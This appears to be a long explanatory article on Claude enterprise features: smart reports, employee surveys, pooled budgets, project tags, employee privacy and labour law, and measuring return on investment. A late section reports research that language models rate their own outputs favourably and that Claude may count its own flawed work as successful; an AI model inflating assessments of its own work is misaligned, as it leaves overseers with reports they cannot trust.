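All 79 clinicians answered the survey, but the log analysis included only the 45 heaviest users. That probably makes the discrepancy more striking, since heavy users should have had the most to gain. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the software may have reduced mental effort more than it saved time, and the clinicians did report much lower mental demand. A company might reasonably pay for that, but it should not count it as time saved.

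The British civil servants were wrong about some tasks and right about others. The Department for Business and Trade asked them to record in diaries how long each task took with Microsoft's assistant and how long they thought it would have taken without it. It then watched 11 people do similar tasks. Users reported savings on data analysis in their diaries, but in the observed sessions users took 25 minutes on an Excel task that non-users finished in about 20, and they scored lower for accuracy. Summarizing reports took users under 13 minutes and non-users more than 41, and the users also did better work. With so few people observed, the times are rough, but they are still a reason not to apply one average saving to every workstream in a smart report.

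*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 participants, on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as arithmetic and simple questions. In one experiment, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They estimated the time without AI well, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but they expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds. Experience within a session didn't correct the error, and people who had just used AI became more convinced that it was faster.

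These forecasts were about very short tasks, and the people who made them didn't do the work themselves, so they don't apply directly to an afternoon with Cowork. But they are a reason to record the time employees spend with Claude instead of asking them to estimate it.

Usage records also point to gains. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) analyzed records at Microsoft from January to April 2026. They estimate that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Merged pull requests are an imperfect measure, but they don't depend on anyone's memory. The increase is substantial, though far smaller than the threefold speed that METR's respondents reported.

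### Who answers, and with their name attached

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who dismiss it. Suppose 200 employees see the card, and 60 answer and report saving an average of four hours a month. The total is 800 hours a month if the other 140 saved just as much, but 240 if they saved nothing. The company can't tell from the export which figure is closer to the truth, and both depend on the 60 having answered accurately.

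Enthusiasts are often overrepresented among survey respondents. Volunteers made up about 70% of the license holders in the British pilot but 82% of those whose diaries the department analyzed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, though many more of its own staff and their contacts did.

Employees who do answer know that their employer will read what they write. The card shows the organization's name and a notice that the answers go to its administrators, not to Anthropic. 林 states that the replies are not anonymous, which follows from the email column in the export. Anthropic's description of the card mentions no warning about that column. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that smart reports are not for evaluating individual performance, but the survey instructions do not repeat this.

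Survey answers with names attached can be biased in either direction. Employees have a reason to praise Claude if their manager champions it or if they want a higher spending limit, and Anthropic's consumption guide recommends surveying the groups that keep reaching their limits. The fourth default question, about losing access to Claude, could strengthen the motive to praise Claude, because a worried team may read the question as a sign that cuts are coming.

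Other employees have a reason to play down their savings. The system administrators in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* said they were now expected to work at AI-assisted speed, with work that used to take months due in a fraction of the time. Employees who report finishing a day's work in half an hour may expect to be given more work, or worry about their jobs. No one has published a comparison of named and anonymous answers to Anthropic's surveys, so the net direction of the bias is unknown.

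Some other survey products offer anonymity. The *Surveys FAQ* from MangoApps, a workplace software company, describes anonymous surveys whose results stay hidden until enough responses have arrived (five by default). A Claude customer could use such a tool for sensitive questions. But with named responses, a company can compare the same person's answers before and after a change, as the Hawaiian study did, and find the colleague whose method others want to copy.

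### Getting better answers

The simplest improvement is to ask about the last task an employee finished with Claude, instead of the most valuable one. Useful questions would be how long the task took (including checking and corrections), whether they used the result, and whether they would have done it at all without Claude.

The last two questions made a large difference in the British study. The Department for Business and Trade counted the time as lost when people had not used the output, or had done a task only because they had the assistant. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

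A company can check the self-reports by picking, say, 20 survey responses at random and comparing the reported times with document histories, support tickets or calendar entries. If employees reported 30 hours on those tasks and the records show 36, they underreported their time by about a sixth. Twenty tasks give only a rough correction, and the records don't show how long the tasks would have taken without Claude. To estimate that, the company needs comparable work done without Claude.

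METR also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased estimates of value than the users themselves. In the British pilot, six colleagues without the assistant had noticed no improvement in the productivity of those who had it. Six people can easily miss a small gain, but these six had no license of their own to justify.

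## How do pooled group budgets work?

Reports and surveys describe work that a team has already done. A pooled group budget limits what the team can still spend this month.

### The rules

A pooled group budget is easy to confuse with a group spend limit, which gives every member the same individual limit. With a $200 group limit, each member of a ten-person group can spend $200. Anthropic's *Spend caps*, a lesson from its online academy, warns that a group limit is not a shared budget.

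A company can use individual limits and pooled group budgets together. Each request then counts against both the member's limit and the group's pool. Members have to stop when they reach their individual limit, even if the pool still has money. They also have to stop when every pool open to them is empty, so a member with $300 left on her own limit couldn't spend it.

A member of several groups may have several pools. Claude draws on the largest first unless an administrator sets a different order. For example, if an analyst belongs to a finance group with a $5,000 pool and an audit group with a $1,000 pool, her requests use the finance pool until it is empty and then the audit pool. The order doesn't depend on what she is working on, so by default the finance group pays for her audit work. If an administrator puts the audit pool first, the audit group pays for her finance work instead.

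Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans* gives separate rules for individual limits. A limit set for one person overrides the group's limit, whether it is higher or lower. Someone in several groups with different limits gets either the highest or the lowest, depending on an organization-wide setting.

A pool caps a group's spending but does not reserve money for it. If five teams each have a $3,000 pool but the organization's limit is $10,000, the teams can spend at most $10,000 in total, and those that spend late in the month may get nothing. The same can happen on a self-serve plan when the prepaid credits run out.

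Spending can also go slightly over a limit because the system checks the limit before it accepts a request but can calculate the cost only afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*. A long Claude Code task consists of many requests, so it may stop partway through. The member keeps everything produced so far and can continue once an administrator raises the limit or the new month begins. Limits reset at midnight UTC on the first of the month, which is late afternoon on the previous day in California.

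A pool counts only what the group spends after the pool is created, so it may allow more spending in its first month than the company intended. If a team has already spent $1,400 when an administrator sets up a $2,000 pool on the 20th, the team could spend a total of $3,400 that month.

### Ten people and $2,000

Suppose a company has $2,000 a month for a team of ten and gives each person a fixed limit of $200, which is in line with the average Anthropic reports for a Claude Code developer. Two members need $500 each and the other eight need $100. The two heavy users have to stop at $200, so $600 of their work goes undone, while the others leave $800 unused.

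The company then replaces the fixed limits with a $2,000 pool and individual limits of $500. The pool covers the team's demand of $1,800, with $200 left over. The company's maximum bill for the team has not changed.

A few months later the eight lighter users need $150 each. Demand is now $2,200, and the pool runs out.

| | Fixed limits of $200 | $2,000 pool | $2,000 pool, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|
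| Demand | $1,800 | $1,800 | $2,200 |
| Spending | $1,200 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| Work not done | $600 | $0 | $200 |
| Budget not used | $800 | $200 | $0 |

Pooling lets people who need more budget use what others in the group leave unspent. It can't make up for a total budget that is too small, and in that case it shifts the shortage onto whoever works late in the month.

If all ten spread their work evenly over 30 days, the pool lasts a little over 27 days and everyone falls 9% short of what they need. If the two heavy users instead spend their $500 each in the first half of the month, the team has spent $1,600 by the end of day 15. The other eight use $40 a day between them, so the remaining $400 lasts ten more days and they have to stop for the last five. The heavy users have already finished their work, so the whole $200 shortage falls on the other eight.

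A pooled budget is worse for someone whose work comes at the end of the month, such as an accountant closing the books. If one of the eight has $150 of work, all in the last two days, only $20 is left in the pool when she starts, and she shares it with seven colleagues. She would get about $14. Under the old fixed limits, she could have done all of her work.

Members who expect the pool to run out also have a reason to start expensive tasks early, which would make it run out sooner. Whether Claude customers behave this way is unknown.

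### Choosing individual limits

GitHub's *Getting started with budget controls* warns customers of its coding assistant, Copilot, that a single heavy user or automated agent session can take a disproportionate share of a shared pool early in the billing cycle. An engineer might do this by accident by leaving several agents running over a weekend. Individual limits are meant to reduce this risk. In the ten-person team, a $500 individual limit caps the two heavy users at $1,000 combined, which leaves $1,000 for the other eight.

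That protection is only partial, because the ten members' limits add up to $5,000, two and a half times the pool. Any four members could empty it by spending up to their limits, so the pool will last only if most members spend much less than that.

The company could instead set limits that add up to the pool, for example $500 for each heavy user and $125 for each of the others. The pool could then never run out before everyone had reached their limit. But pooling would serve no purpose, because the limits would again be fixed shares and the eight people who need $150 would have to stop at $125. A lower individual limit protects colleagues more but leaves the member less room for an unusually busy month. Anthropic advises treating the individual limit as a guardrail, not as an equal share of the pool.

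Administrators should be careful with the "Unlimited" setting. Choosing it for one member removes any group or seat limit on that person, which leaves the rest of the group with no protection from that member's spending. The pool and the organization-wide limit still apply.

The risk of running out also depends on the size of the group. Suppose the heavy users change from month to month, and each member independently has a one-in-five chance of needing $500 and otherwise needs $100. Average demand for ten people is still $1,800, but a $2,000 pool runs out if three or more of them have a busy month, which has about a 32% chance of happening. For 100 people with a $20,000 pool, the same amount per person, the chance of running out is about 9%, because busy and quiet months balance out better in a large group.

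This advantage depends on members having their busy months at different times. If a product deadline or a switch to a more expensive default model raised everyone's spending at once, a large pool would run out as easily as a small one.

Reducing demand is sometimes a better response to a shortage than enlarging the pool. If a cheaper model cut the two heavy users' costs by 20%, the team's demand would fall from $2,200 to $2,000, and the existing pool would cover it. Anthropic also suggests clearer guidance on which model to use or a cap on the effort setting.

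### Alerts and requests for more

Billing administrators get emails when a group has used 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% of its pool. For the ten-person team, the emails come at $1,000, $1,500, $1,900 and $2,000.

The first two alerts are useful only if the administrator compares them with the date. A pool that will last exactly 30 days reaches 50% after 15 days and 75% after 22.5. With $2,200 of evenly spread demand, those emails arrive after about 13.5 and 20.5 days, a difference small enough to overlook. The 95% alert is hard to misread, but it leaves the team little more than a day before it has to stop.

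A member who reaches a limit can click "Request more usage" in Claude to ask the administrators for a higher one. Anthropic says large organizations often handle these requests in their own ticketing systems. Their software can automatically approve or deny requests for higher individual limits, but it cannot yet change a pool. If the pool is empty, raising the member's own limit has no effect, and someone has to raise the pool by hand in the settings.

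Only owners and people with permission to manage billing can change a group's pool. That permission covers the whole organization, so a company can't let the head of marketing change marketing's pool without also letting them change every other group's. Anthropic suggests appointing a "group owner" in each department who reviews usage and answers questions but doesn't need an administrator's powers. This keeps control of the money with a few people, but the person who knows whether the work is worth another $500 has to persuade someone who may not know.

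Administrators can check whether limits are too tight by looking at "member-days lost" on the usage page. In the original example, each of the two heavy users, if they spend evenly, reaches the fixed $200 limit after 12 days and loses the other 18, for a total of 36 member-days lost. The figure measures only time, and a day without Claude may delay an important release or have no effect on the company.

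Individual and group limits do not cap spending on work that employees give Claude in a shared Slack channel. The organization as a whole pays for that work, and an administrator has to set a separate limit for Slack.

### Older seat plans

On usage-based plans, a pool counts everything its members spend. 林 reports that on the older contracts with Standard and Premium seats, it counts only the usage credits that members spend beyond their seats' allowances. The customer has to switch on these credits before a pool can work.

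The same pool therefore covers much less work after a contract renews. Suppose a team's monthly work would cost $3,000 at standard API rates, and the allowances included with its seats cover $2,000 of that. Before renewal, the team draws $1,000 a month from its pool. Afterwards it draws the full $3,000, so a $2,000 pool that was only half used each month would run out in about 20 days.

On these older plans, a new pool can also loosen an existing limit. Administrators can cap the credits each Standard or Premium seat holder may use. But if the organization applies the lowest of a member's limits, Anthropic ignores the seat cap for anyone in a group with an active pool, unless the cap is zero. An employee with a $100 seat cap and no other individual limit could then spend the whole pool. The company can prevent this by setting an individual limit for the group when it creates the pool.

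### Charging costs to projects

Pools show which group spent the money but not which client or project it was for. On 6 November 2026, nine days after the launch, Anthropic added project tags to record this, according to its *Release notes*. The tags, which are in beta, let eligible Enterprise customers label projects in Claude (workspaces for related conversations and files) with the accounting codes they already use. A law firm might use its client-matter numbers, which identify a client and a case, and an engineering company might use the charge codes on its timesheets.

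If a lawyer in the litigation group spends $420 in a project for one client and $180 in a project for another, the litigation pool falls by $600, which the firm can divide between the clients using the tags. If tax lawyers also work for the first client, their spending comes out of the tax group's pool, but the firm can use the same tag to add it to the client's total.

The totals will usually be incomplete, because tags work only inside projects and do not cover every Claude product. If a lawyer asks a question outside the client's project, for example, the cost has no tag. Suppose the firm finds $4,000 tagged to client A, $3,000 tagged to client B and $3,000 with no tag. It could divide the untagged amount in the same ratio, adding about $1,714 to A's share and $1,286 to B's. That is fair only if the untagged work was for the same clients in the same proportions, which the firm can't tell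 from the tags.

Finance staff also need to reconcile reported spending with the invoice. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* states that exported spending reports should closely match the invoice, but that spending grouped by tag may not. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to know which projects use Claude most, but a law firm that passes the costs on to its clients should check the tagged amounts against its invoice before billing them.

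A company that charges costs to departments instead of projects does not need tags, because it can download spending by group through Anthropic's analytics API. Those figures can change until seven days after the month ends, so a finance department that closes its books on the third would be using provisional numbers.

Everyone in the organization can see tag names and values. A firm advising on a secret merger should therefore tag the work with a number that means nothing to other employees instead of the client's name.

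## What can managers see about individual employees?

By default, a smart report lists a team's sessions without naming the employees who ran them. If a company turns on the setting "Allow attribution to individual users", authorized viewers can reveal the employee's name and the session's identifier, and the system logs each reveal, as 林 reports. The company can use the log to see who looked up a name, but the log will deter few managers if nobody checks it.

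Even with names switched on, a report gives managers Claude's one-paragraph summary of a session, not the conversation itself. A report covers a past period, so *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) overstates how closely a manager can follow someone when it describes a tool that reports on work "throughout the day". A summary can still embarrass an employee, for example by showing that a senior analyst asked Claude to explain a basic formula.

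### Restricted topics

Some sessions get no summary. Anthropic lists seven kinds of restricted topics:

- protected characteristics, such as race, religion, age or disability
- physical and mental health, including pregnancy and medical leave
- union activity, including coworkers' discussions of pay or working conditions
- harassment complaints, whistleblowing and privileged legal matters about the workplace
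- political or religious views
- personal life, such as family or money troubles
- feelings about a named person, or that person's morale

Administrators can't ask custom questions about these topics, and customers can't turn the restrictions off. Personal conversations get extra protection:

| | Ordinary work | Personal conversation | Other restricted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts toward team totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
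| Has a summary | Yes | No | No |
| Appears as a single session | Yes | No | Apparently yes |
| Viewers can reveal the name | If attribution is on | No | Unclear |

The last column could be a problem if an employee asks Claude for help with, say, a harassment complaint. If the session is listed with a date and a cost but no summary, a manager can guess that it involved a restricted topic. If the manager can also reveal the employee's name, she learns that this employee discussed something sensitive, though not what it was.

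The restrictions also depend on Claude recognizing the topic. If 20 of 1,000 sampled sessions involve restricted topics and Claude recognizes 95% of those 20, one restricted session will get an ordinary summary. Sessions that mix work with a restricted topic are probably the hardest to classify. An employee who asks Claude to plan a project around her medical leave is doing ordinary work, but an accurate summary of it might mention the leave.

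### Who can run, share and delete reports

Administrators can run reports, and a company can also let team leads and people with a custom analytics role do so. According to 林, it can delegate this access by department, cost center or group. Anthropic argues for delegation on the grounds that the people closest to the work can act on the findings. But a team lead often writes the team's performance reviews too, and is the person most likely to recognize whose work a summary describes.

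Anyone who shares a report chooses the recipients by name. The link works only for those recipients and for administrators who can already view reports. If the organization has turned on attribution, the person sharing can also let the recipients see names, so employees without an administrative role may see those names.

Administrators can delete any report, but they must archive it first. Deleting a report doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded as web pages.

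Anthropic also says on its *Claude Enterprise* page that it doesn't train its models on customers' prompts and responses by default. This policy doesn't limit what an employer can learn from those conversations.

### Named data outside smart reports

Employers can see how much each person uses Claude without smart reports. The separate analytics dashboard shows usage and cost by user, alongside outputs such as the number of files edited, Anthropic said when it announced its spending controls. An administrator can also ask Claude for the top spenders or the least active users. Each answer names up to 20 people, according to Anthropic's *Use analytics chat to ask Claude about usage*.

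Cowork can produce still more detailed logs for a company's security staff, showing which files Claude read or changed, which tools it called and whether a person approved each action. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* explains that an account identifier links these logs to records from the Compliance API, a data feed for compliance departments. The company has access to that feed, though a line manager normally wouldn't.

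A manager can use these sources to identify an employee in an anonymous smart report. Suppose the dashboard shows that, at list price, the five members of a team spent $620, $240, $180, $90 and $70 over four weeks. A smart report on the same team, products and dates lists a session that cost $310. Only the person who spent $620 could have run it. The manager has identified that person without turning on attribution, and the log of reveals has no record of it.

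In a small team, a manager may not need the dashboard to identify an employee's sessions. If only one of six people handles payroll, the payroll sessions are almost certainly that person's. Administrators can also create groups by hand, up to 1,000 per organization. If Anthropic sets no minimum group size for reports, they could run a report on a group of two people, or even one.

Anthropic protects individuals in Clio's results with a minimum group size. It lists no such minimum for smart reports, only two guardrails on restricted topics. A customer could set its own minimum, such as ten people per report. That would make it harder to guess who a report describes, but it wouldn't protect someone whose work or spending stands out even in a larger group.

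Wilkins points out that outsiders used common language models to identify people in an earlier set of interviews that Anthropic had released as anonymous. Identifying people is easier for managers, because they already know who works on what.

### The rule against evaluating individuals

Anthropic tells customers not to use smart reports to evaluate individual performance or make employment decisions, but little in the product enforces this. Once attribution is on, a manager can look up the names behind the ten most expensive sessions and take the list to a performance review. Anthropic blocks custom questions about health and union activity, but its list of restricted topics doesn't include individual performance.

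Anthropic would also struggle to detect a violation. A manager can read a report and later lower an employee's rating in a different program, without mentioning Claude. The employee may never learn that the report affected the rating.

Contract terms could give the rule more force, but the public ones are broad. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, as copied on the website ConductAtlas, bars customers from using Anthropic's products to violate privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". This clause adds little where the law allows an employer to evaluate staff from their Claude records. A customer's own contract may contain stricter terms, but it would normally be up to Anthropic to enforce them against a paying customer, since the employees aren't parties to the contract.

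The rule still gives a company's legal department or works council a reason to object when a manager wants to rank employees. It also affects which party has legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

### The law in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. The law therefore still covers a session when the user's name is hidden but an administrator can reveal it.

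An employer needs a legal basis for processing such data. Consent rarely works because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Companies therefore usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the employees' rights. They must tell employees what they collect and why, and collect no more than they need. A company that runs reports to find missing connectors can't simply reuse those reports in a pay review.

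If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to employees, the company must assess that risk in writing before the monitoring starts. Employees can also request a copy of their data, for example to find out whether a report includes them. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, union membership, and political or religious beliefs. Anthropic's restrictions help protect this data, but not completely, because Claude has to read a conversation to recognize that it concerns someone's health.

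Many European companies also have works councils, elected bodies that represent employees. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this requirement even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone, so Anthropic's rule against evaluating individuals would not remove it. French employers must consult the works council about new technology but don't need its consent.

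In 2024, a works council in Hamburg, Germany, tried to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The labor court ruled that the council had no right to a say over monitoring, because employees used private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did there. Claude Enterprise accounts, by contrast, belong to the company, which can see in a smart report what employees do with them.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, and AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Once the rules apply, employers will have to tell workers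 and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and assign competent people to oversee it.

Whether smart reports are high-risk depends largely on their intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions and marketing. Anthropic tells customers not to evaluate individuals, which strengthens its case that the reports aren't high-risk. A regulator might disagree, since the reports analyze what employees do and can identify them. But if the reports aren't high-risk and a customer uses them to rate employees anyway, the customer could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, which are much heavier than a user's. That customer may therefore be taking a greater legal risk than Anthropic is.

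### The law in the United States

American employers have more freedom. No general federal law requires them to justify monitoring work accounts or get employees' agreement, and the federal law on intercepting communications has exceptions for consent and some business uses. Companies commonly get consent through a policy that employees accept when they join.

Some states go further. New York requires employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, phone or internet use. In California, people who work for larger companies can ask what personal information their employer holds about them.

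Federal labor law also protects most private-sector employees, unionized or not, when they discuss pay or working conditions with one another, and it bars employers from spying on union organizing. Anthropic's restriction on union topics therefore also protects its American customers legally. If a manager used a report to decide whom to dismiss, laws against discrimination would apply.

### Microsoft's Productivity Score

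Microsoft faced similar objections in 2020. Its Productivity Score rated how an organization used Microsoft 365 and let administrators see named employees' activity over 28 days, such as how often they sent email or used chat. In November the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl called it a workplace surveillance tool, and the press reported his criticism.

Microsoft replied that it had never designed the score to rate individuals, much as Anthropic says about smart reports. But on 1 December 2020 Microsoft also announced that it would remove individual names from the product and show those measures only for the organization as a whole. It later renamed the product Adoption Score.

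In 2021, Microsoft began hiding names by default in its separate usage reports, but it let administrators turn them back on. Anthropic's approach to smart reports resembles these usage reports more than the revised Productivity Score. However, Microsoft's usage reports counted activities such as emails sent, while a smart report could attach an employee's name to a description of what they were trying to do and what went wrong.

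### What employers gain and employees risk

Employers have good reasons to want these reports. If forty sessions failed because nobody had set up a connector, the company can fix the problem for the whole team without seeing anyone's name.

Names are more useful for spreading good practice. If one employee has found a quick way to prepare client briefings, her manager may want her to teach the others. The company could instead describe the method to the team and ask whoever developed it to come forward, so that the employee can decide whether to be identified. It could also ask for tips in a survey, although survey responses include names too.

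Administrators sometimes do need to identify an employee to control costs, for instance when one person's agents use up most of a team's budget. The dashboard already shows who that is, so the administrator can ask the employee about the work without reading summaries of every session.

Employees' main worry is surveillance. Companies have long kept logs of email and internet use, and an employer can fairly defend keeping records of Claude Enterprise use because it is also a work tool. But most managers did not have time to read thousands of conversations, and Claude now reads them and gives managers a list to look through.

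People may also use Claude less freely if they think someone is watching. Ragnar Heil, who runs workshops on Microsoft's Copilot, writes in *Can My Boss See This?* (2026) that employees keep asking him the question in his title, and that those who ask are rarely hiding anything dishonest. He argues that people police themselves when they merely suspect that someone is looking. His evidence is anecdotal, but an employee who fears looking incompetent has an obvious reason not to ask Claude a basic question, even though that is often when Claude would help most.

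Anthropic's own research gives some support to this concern. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, one executive found that employees didn't want to disclose how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question staff about drops in efficiency. These may not have been smart reports, and a few interviews can't establish how common the practice is, but they show that some managers do use such data this way.

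The same article reports that, among AI uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. That helps explain why some employees keep their savings to themselves.

The reports would also be less accurate if employees hid or changed how they use Claude. An employee who knows that managers see sessions ranked by cost could split one $60 task into three $20 sessions, which would each rank lower without saving the company money. Others might use a personal Claude account for work they don't want managers to see, and the company can't measure that use or protect its data there.

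Some work conversations involve private matters, even though Anthropic keeps personal conversations out of the session lists and an employer can say that employees shouldn't use a work account for them anyway. Someone returning from medical leave, for example, may need to ask Claude how to explain the gap in a project schedule, and she has to trust Claude to recognize the topic as restricted. A company could reduce the privacy risk by leaving attribution off and telling employees, before the first report runs, who will read it.

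## Do these tools measure return on investment?

These tools measure part of the cost and describe some of the benefit, but they do not measure return on investment (ROI) by themselves. 林 wrote the day after the launch that reports and surveys alone cannot prove how many hours a company saved or how much its productivity rose. To calculate ROI, a company has to add the missing costs, put a price on the benefit, and work out how much of it would have come without Claude.

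### Costs outside the report

A smart report calculates usage at list price, so a customer with a discount has to correct the figure. The report also leaves out the $20 monthly seat fee, which is a small share of the cost for a heavy user but two-thirds of it for someone who uses $10 of tokens a month.

Anthropic's systems don't record other costs, such as training, setting up connectors, and the time employees spend checking and correcting Claude's output. This time can easily cost more than the tokens. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes correcting an email draft that cost $0.40 to generate, the total cost of the draft is $10.40.

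Companies also have to decide when to count a cost. If a company charges a $6,000 training course entirely to the first month, that month's return will look very poor, even though employees may use what they learned for a year or more.

### Benefits without a price

Smart reports group sessions by what they produced and describe the outcomes, but they don't assign a dollar value to them. Two contract summaries could look the same in a report even if one saved the company $300 it would have paid an outside lawyer and the other saved nothing because nobody would have asked for it without Claude.

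To tell them apart, the company needs to know what would have happened without Claude. A transcript records what the employee and Claude did, but usually not what the employee would have done otherwise. A more capable model could read the transcript more accurately, but it still couldn't find information the transcript lacks.

### One support team, four answers

Suppose a customer-support team of ten starts using Claude, and the number of customer requests (tickets) it closes rises from 1,000 to 1,300 a month. Over the same period, a similar team without Claude goes from 1,000 to 1,150. The company values each closed ticket at $40.

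The team's usage costs $3,000 a month. Other costs come to $1,500: $200 in seat fees, $500 for training (the $6,000 course spread over a year), and $800 for the 20 hours a supervisor spends checking Claude's drafts. The time team members spend on their own checking is not counted as a separate cost because it has already reduced the number of tickets they close.

A manager who credits Claude with all 300 extra tickets and counts only usage gets

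ROI = (300 × $40 − $3,000) ÷ $3,000 = 300%

The other team's growth suggests that 150 of those tickets would have come anyway. Crediting Claude with the remaining 150 and counting all costs gives

ROI = (150 × $40 − $4,500) ÷ $4,500 = 33%

| | Usage cost only | All costs |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 extra tickets | 300% | 167% |
| 150 extra tickets | 100% | 33% |

A smart report would give the manager an estimate of the $3,000 and perhaps a breakdown of the sessions that drafted replies. The ticket counts are in the company's help-desk software, and the $40 is the company's own judgment. The company does save $40 a ticket if it would otherwise pay an outside call center that much. If the extra tickets would have waited until the next morning, they are worth less, and the team loses money on Claude if they are worth less than $30 each.

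Quality also affects the return. Suppose 65 of the 1,300 tickets came from customers who had to write in again because Claude's first answer was wrong. The true gain would then be 85 tickets, and the ROI would be -24%.

Even the comparison with the second team is weak evidence, because ticket numbers vary by chance. If they varied only as much as random counts do, the 95% margin of error on the 150 tickets would be about 131, and the ROI could be anywhere from minus 83% to 150%. With a year of data before and after the change, the margin would fall to about 38 tickets a month, and the ROI could be anywhere from roughly zero to 67%. Real teams' ticket numbers usually vary more than this, since people fall ill and products break.

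### Ways to find a counterfactual

The most reliable method is for the company to randomly choose which employees get Claude, then compare the two groups' output. With enough people, the groups should be similar in everything except access. This relies on one group's access not affecting the other's work, which isn't the case if employees with Claude help colleagues without it.

Some employees who win the lottery won't use Claude, so the company should compare everyone offered access with everyone who wasn't. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem the lottery was meant to solve, because employees who are keen to use Claude may have been more productive to begin with. If the group offered access completes 6% more work and 60% of them use Claude, the effect on users is about 6% ÷ 0.6 = 10%, provided that access makes no difference to the rest.

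In a staggered rollout, every team gets Claude eventually, but some get it months before others. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. This comparison assumes that early and late teams would otherwise have followed the same trend. If managers send the most enthusiastic teams first, the early results will probably look too good. Drawing lots for the order would avoid this. The comparison also assumes that the waiting teams don't change their behavior in advance, for instance by putting off work until Claude arrives.

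The support example uses the third method, a matched comparison team. The company looks for a team with similar work, size and past results, and assumes that without Claude the two would have continued to change in the same way. It can check whether their ticket counts moved together in the year before one team got Claude, but other differences, such as whether that team also had a more ambitious manager, are hard to check.

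Comparing whole companies is harder still. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, describes a study that OpenAI published in August. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees used ChatGPT. But the revenue figures came from before those employees began using it, so they can't show whether ChatGPT raised revenue. Forlini adds that the most lucrative companies were the most likely to adopt AI early. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found similarly that more productive British firms were more likely to use AI. In a simple comparison of adopters with other companies, a lead that the adopters already had would therefore look like an effect of AI.

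Companies have several reasons not to run these tests. Managers don't like to withhold a tool they think is useful, and employees may refuse to give it up, as many of the developers in METR's second trial did for some of their tasks. If everyone already has Claude, no comparison group is left. If a test takes six months, the company may have replaced the model by the time it gets the results. Legal or strategy teams often have no output that can sensibly be counted. And an executive who championed the purchase has little to gain from a test that might show it was a mistake.

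### What field studies have found

Two large studies cited by Yotzov and colleagues show that measuring output is possible. Both covered AI tools that were older and much weaker than those Claude customers use now.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, close to the 13% gain in the ticket example (from 1,150 to 1,300). Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A company with mostly veteran staff should therefore expect a smaller gain from a similar tool.

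Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers who used GitHub's Copilot, then mainly an autocomplete tool, completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. A company with 50 developers can't expect a precise answer from its own experiment if nearly 5,000 developers give a range that wide.

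An increase in output is still not an ROI, because the value of the extra output depends on the company. Completing 26 percent more tasks might be worth a great deal to a company with a long list of features its customers want, but very little to one where slow legal review delays releases.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

For a company that can't run an experiment, the outcomes in its smart reports may be an unreliable substitute, because Claude is judging its own work when it decides what each session produced and what went wrong. If Claude misunderstood a tax rule when it wrote a memo, it may well misunderstand the rule again when it reads the transcript, and count the memo as a success.

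Language models can also favor their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 rated their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Those models are old, and the task was much simpler than judging an afternoon's work. Claude also isn't always lenient, and it wrote overly negative group titles in Anthropic's research.

A bigger problem may be that some failures are easier to see than others. When code crashes, the error message is in the transcript, but nothing there flags a wrong figure in a well-written market analysis, and the employee may not notice it until a client complains. Claude could therefore report more failures for programmers than for analysts even if both got equally good work from it. A manager who moved money from coding to analysis on that basis might be making a mistake.

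A company can test Claude's ratings by asking staff to grade a random sample of sessions without seeing how Claude rated them. Suppose Claude rates 90 of 100 sessions as successful, but the employees who ran them say they used the results of only 72 of those 90, plus 2 of the 10 that Claude rated as failures. The true success rate is then 74%, and at $5 a session, each useful result costs $6.76 instead of the $5.56 calculated from Claude's ratings. Using another company's model as the judge would avoid self-preference, but that model would have the same incomplete transcripts.

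### Anthropic's estimate of time savings

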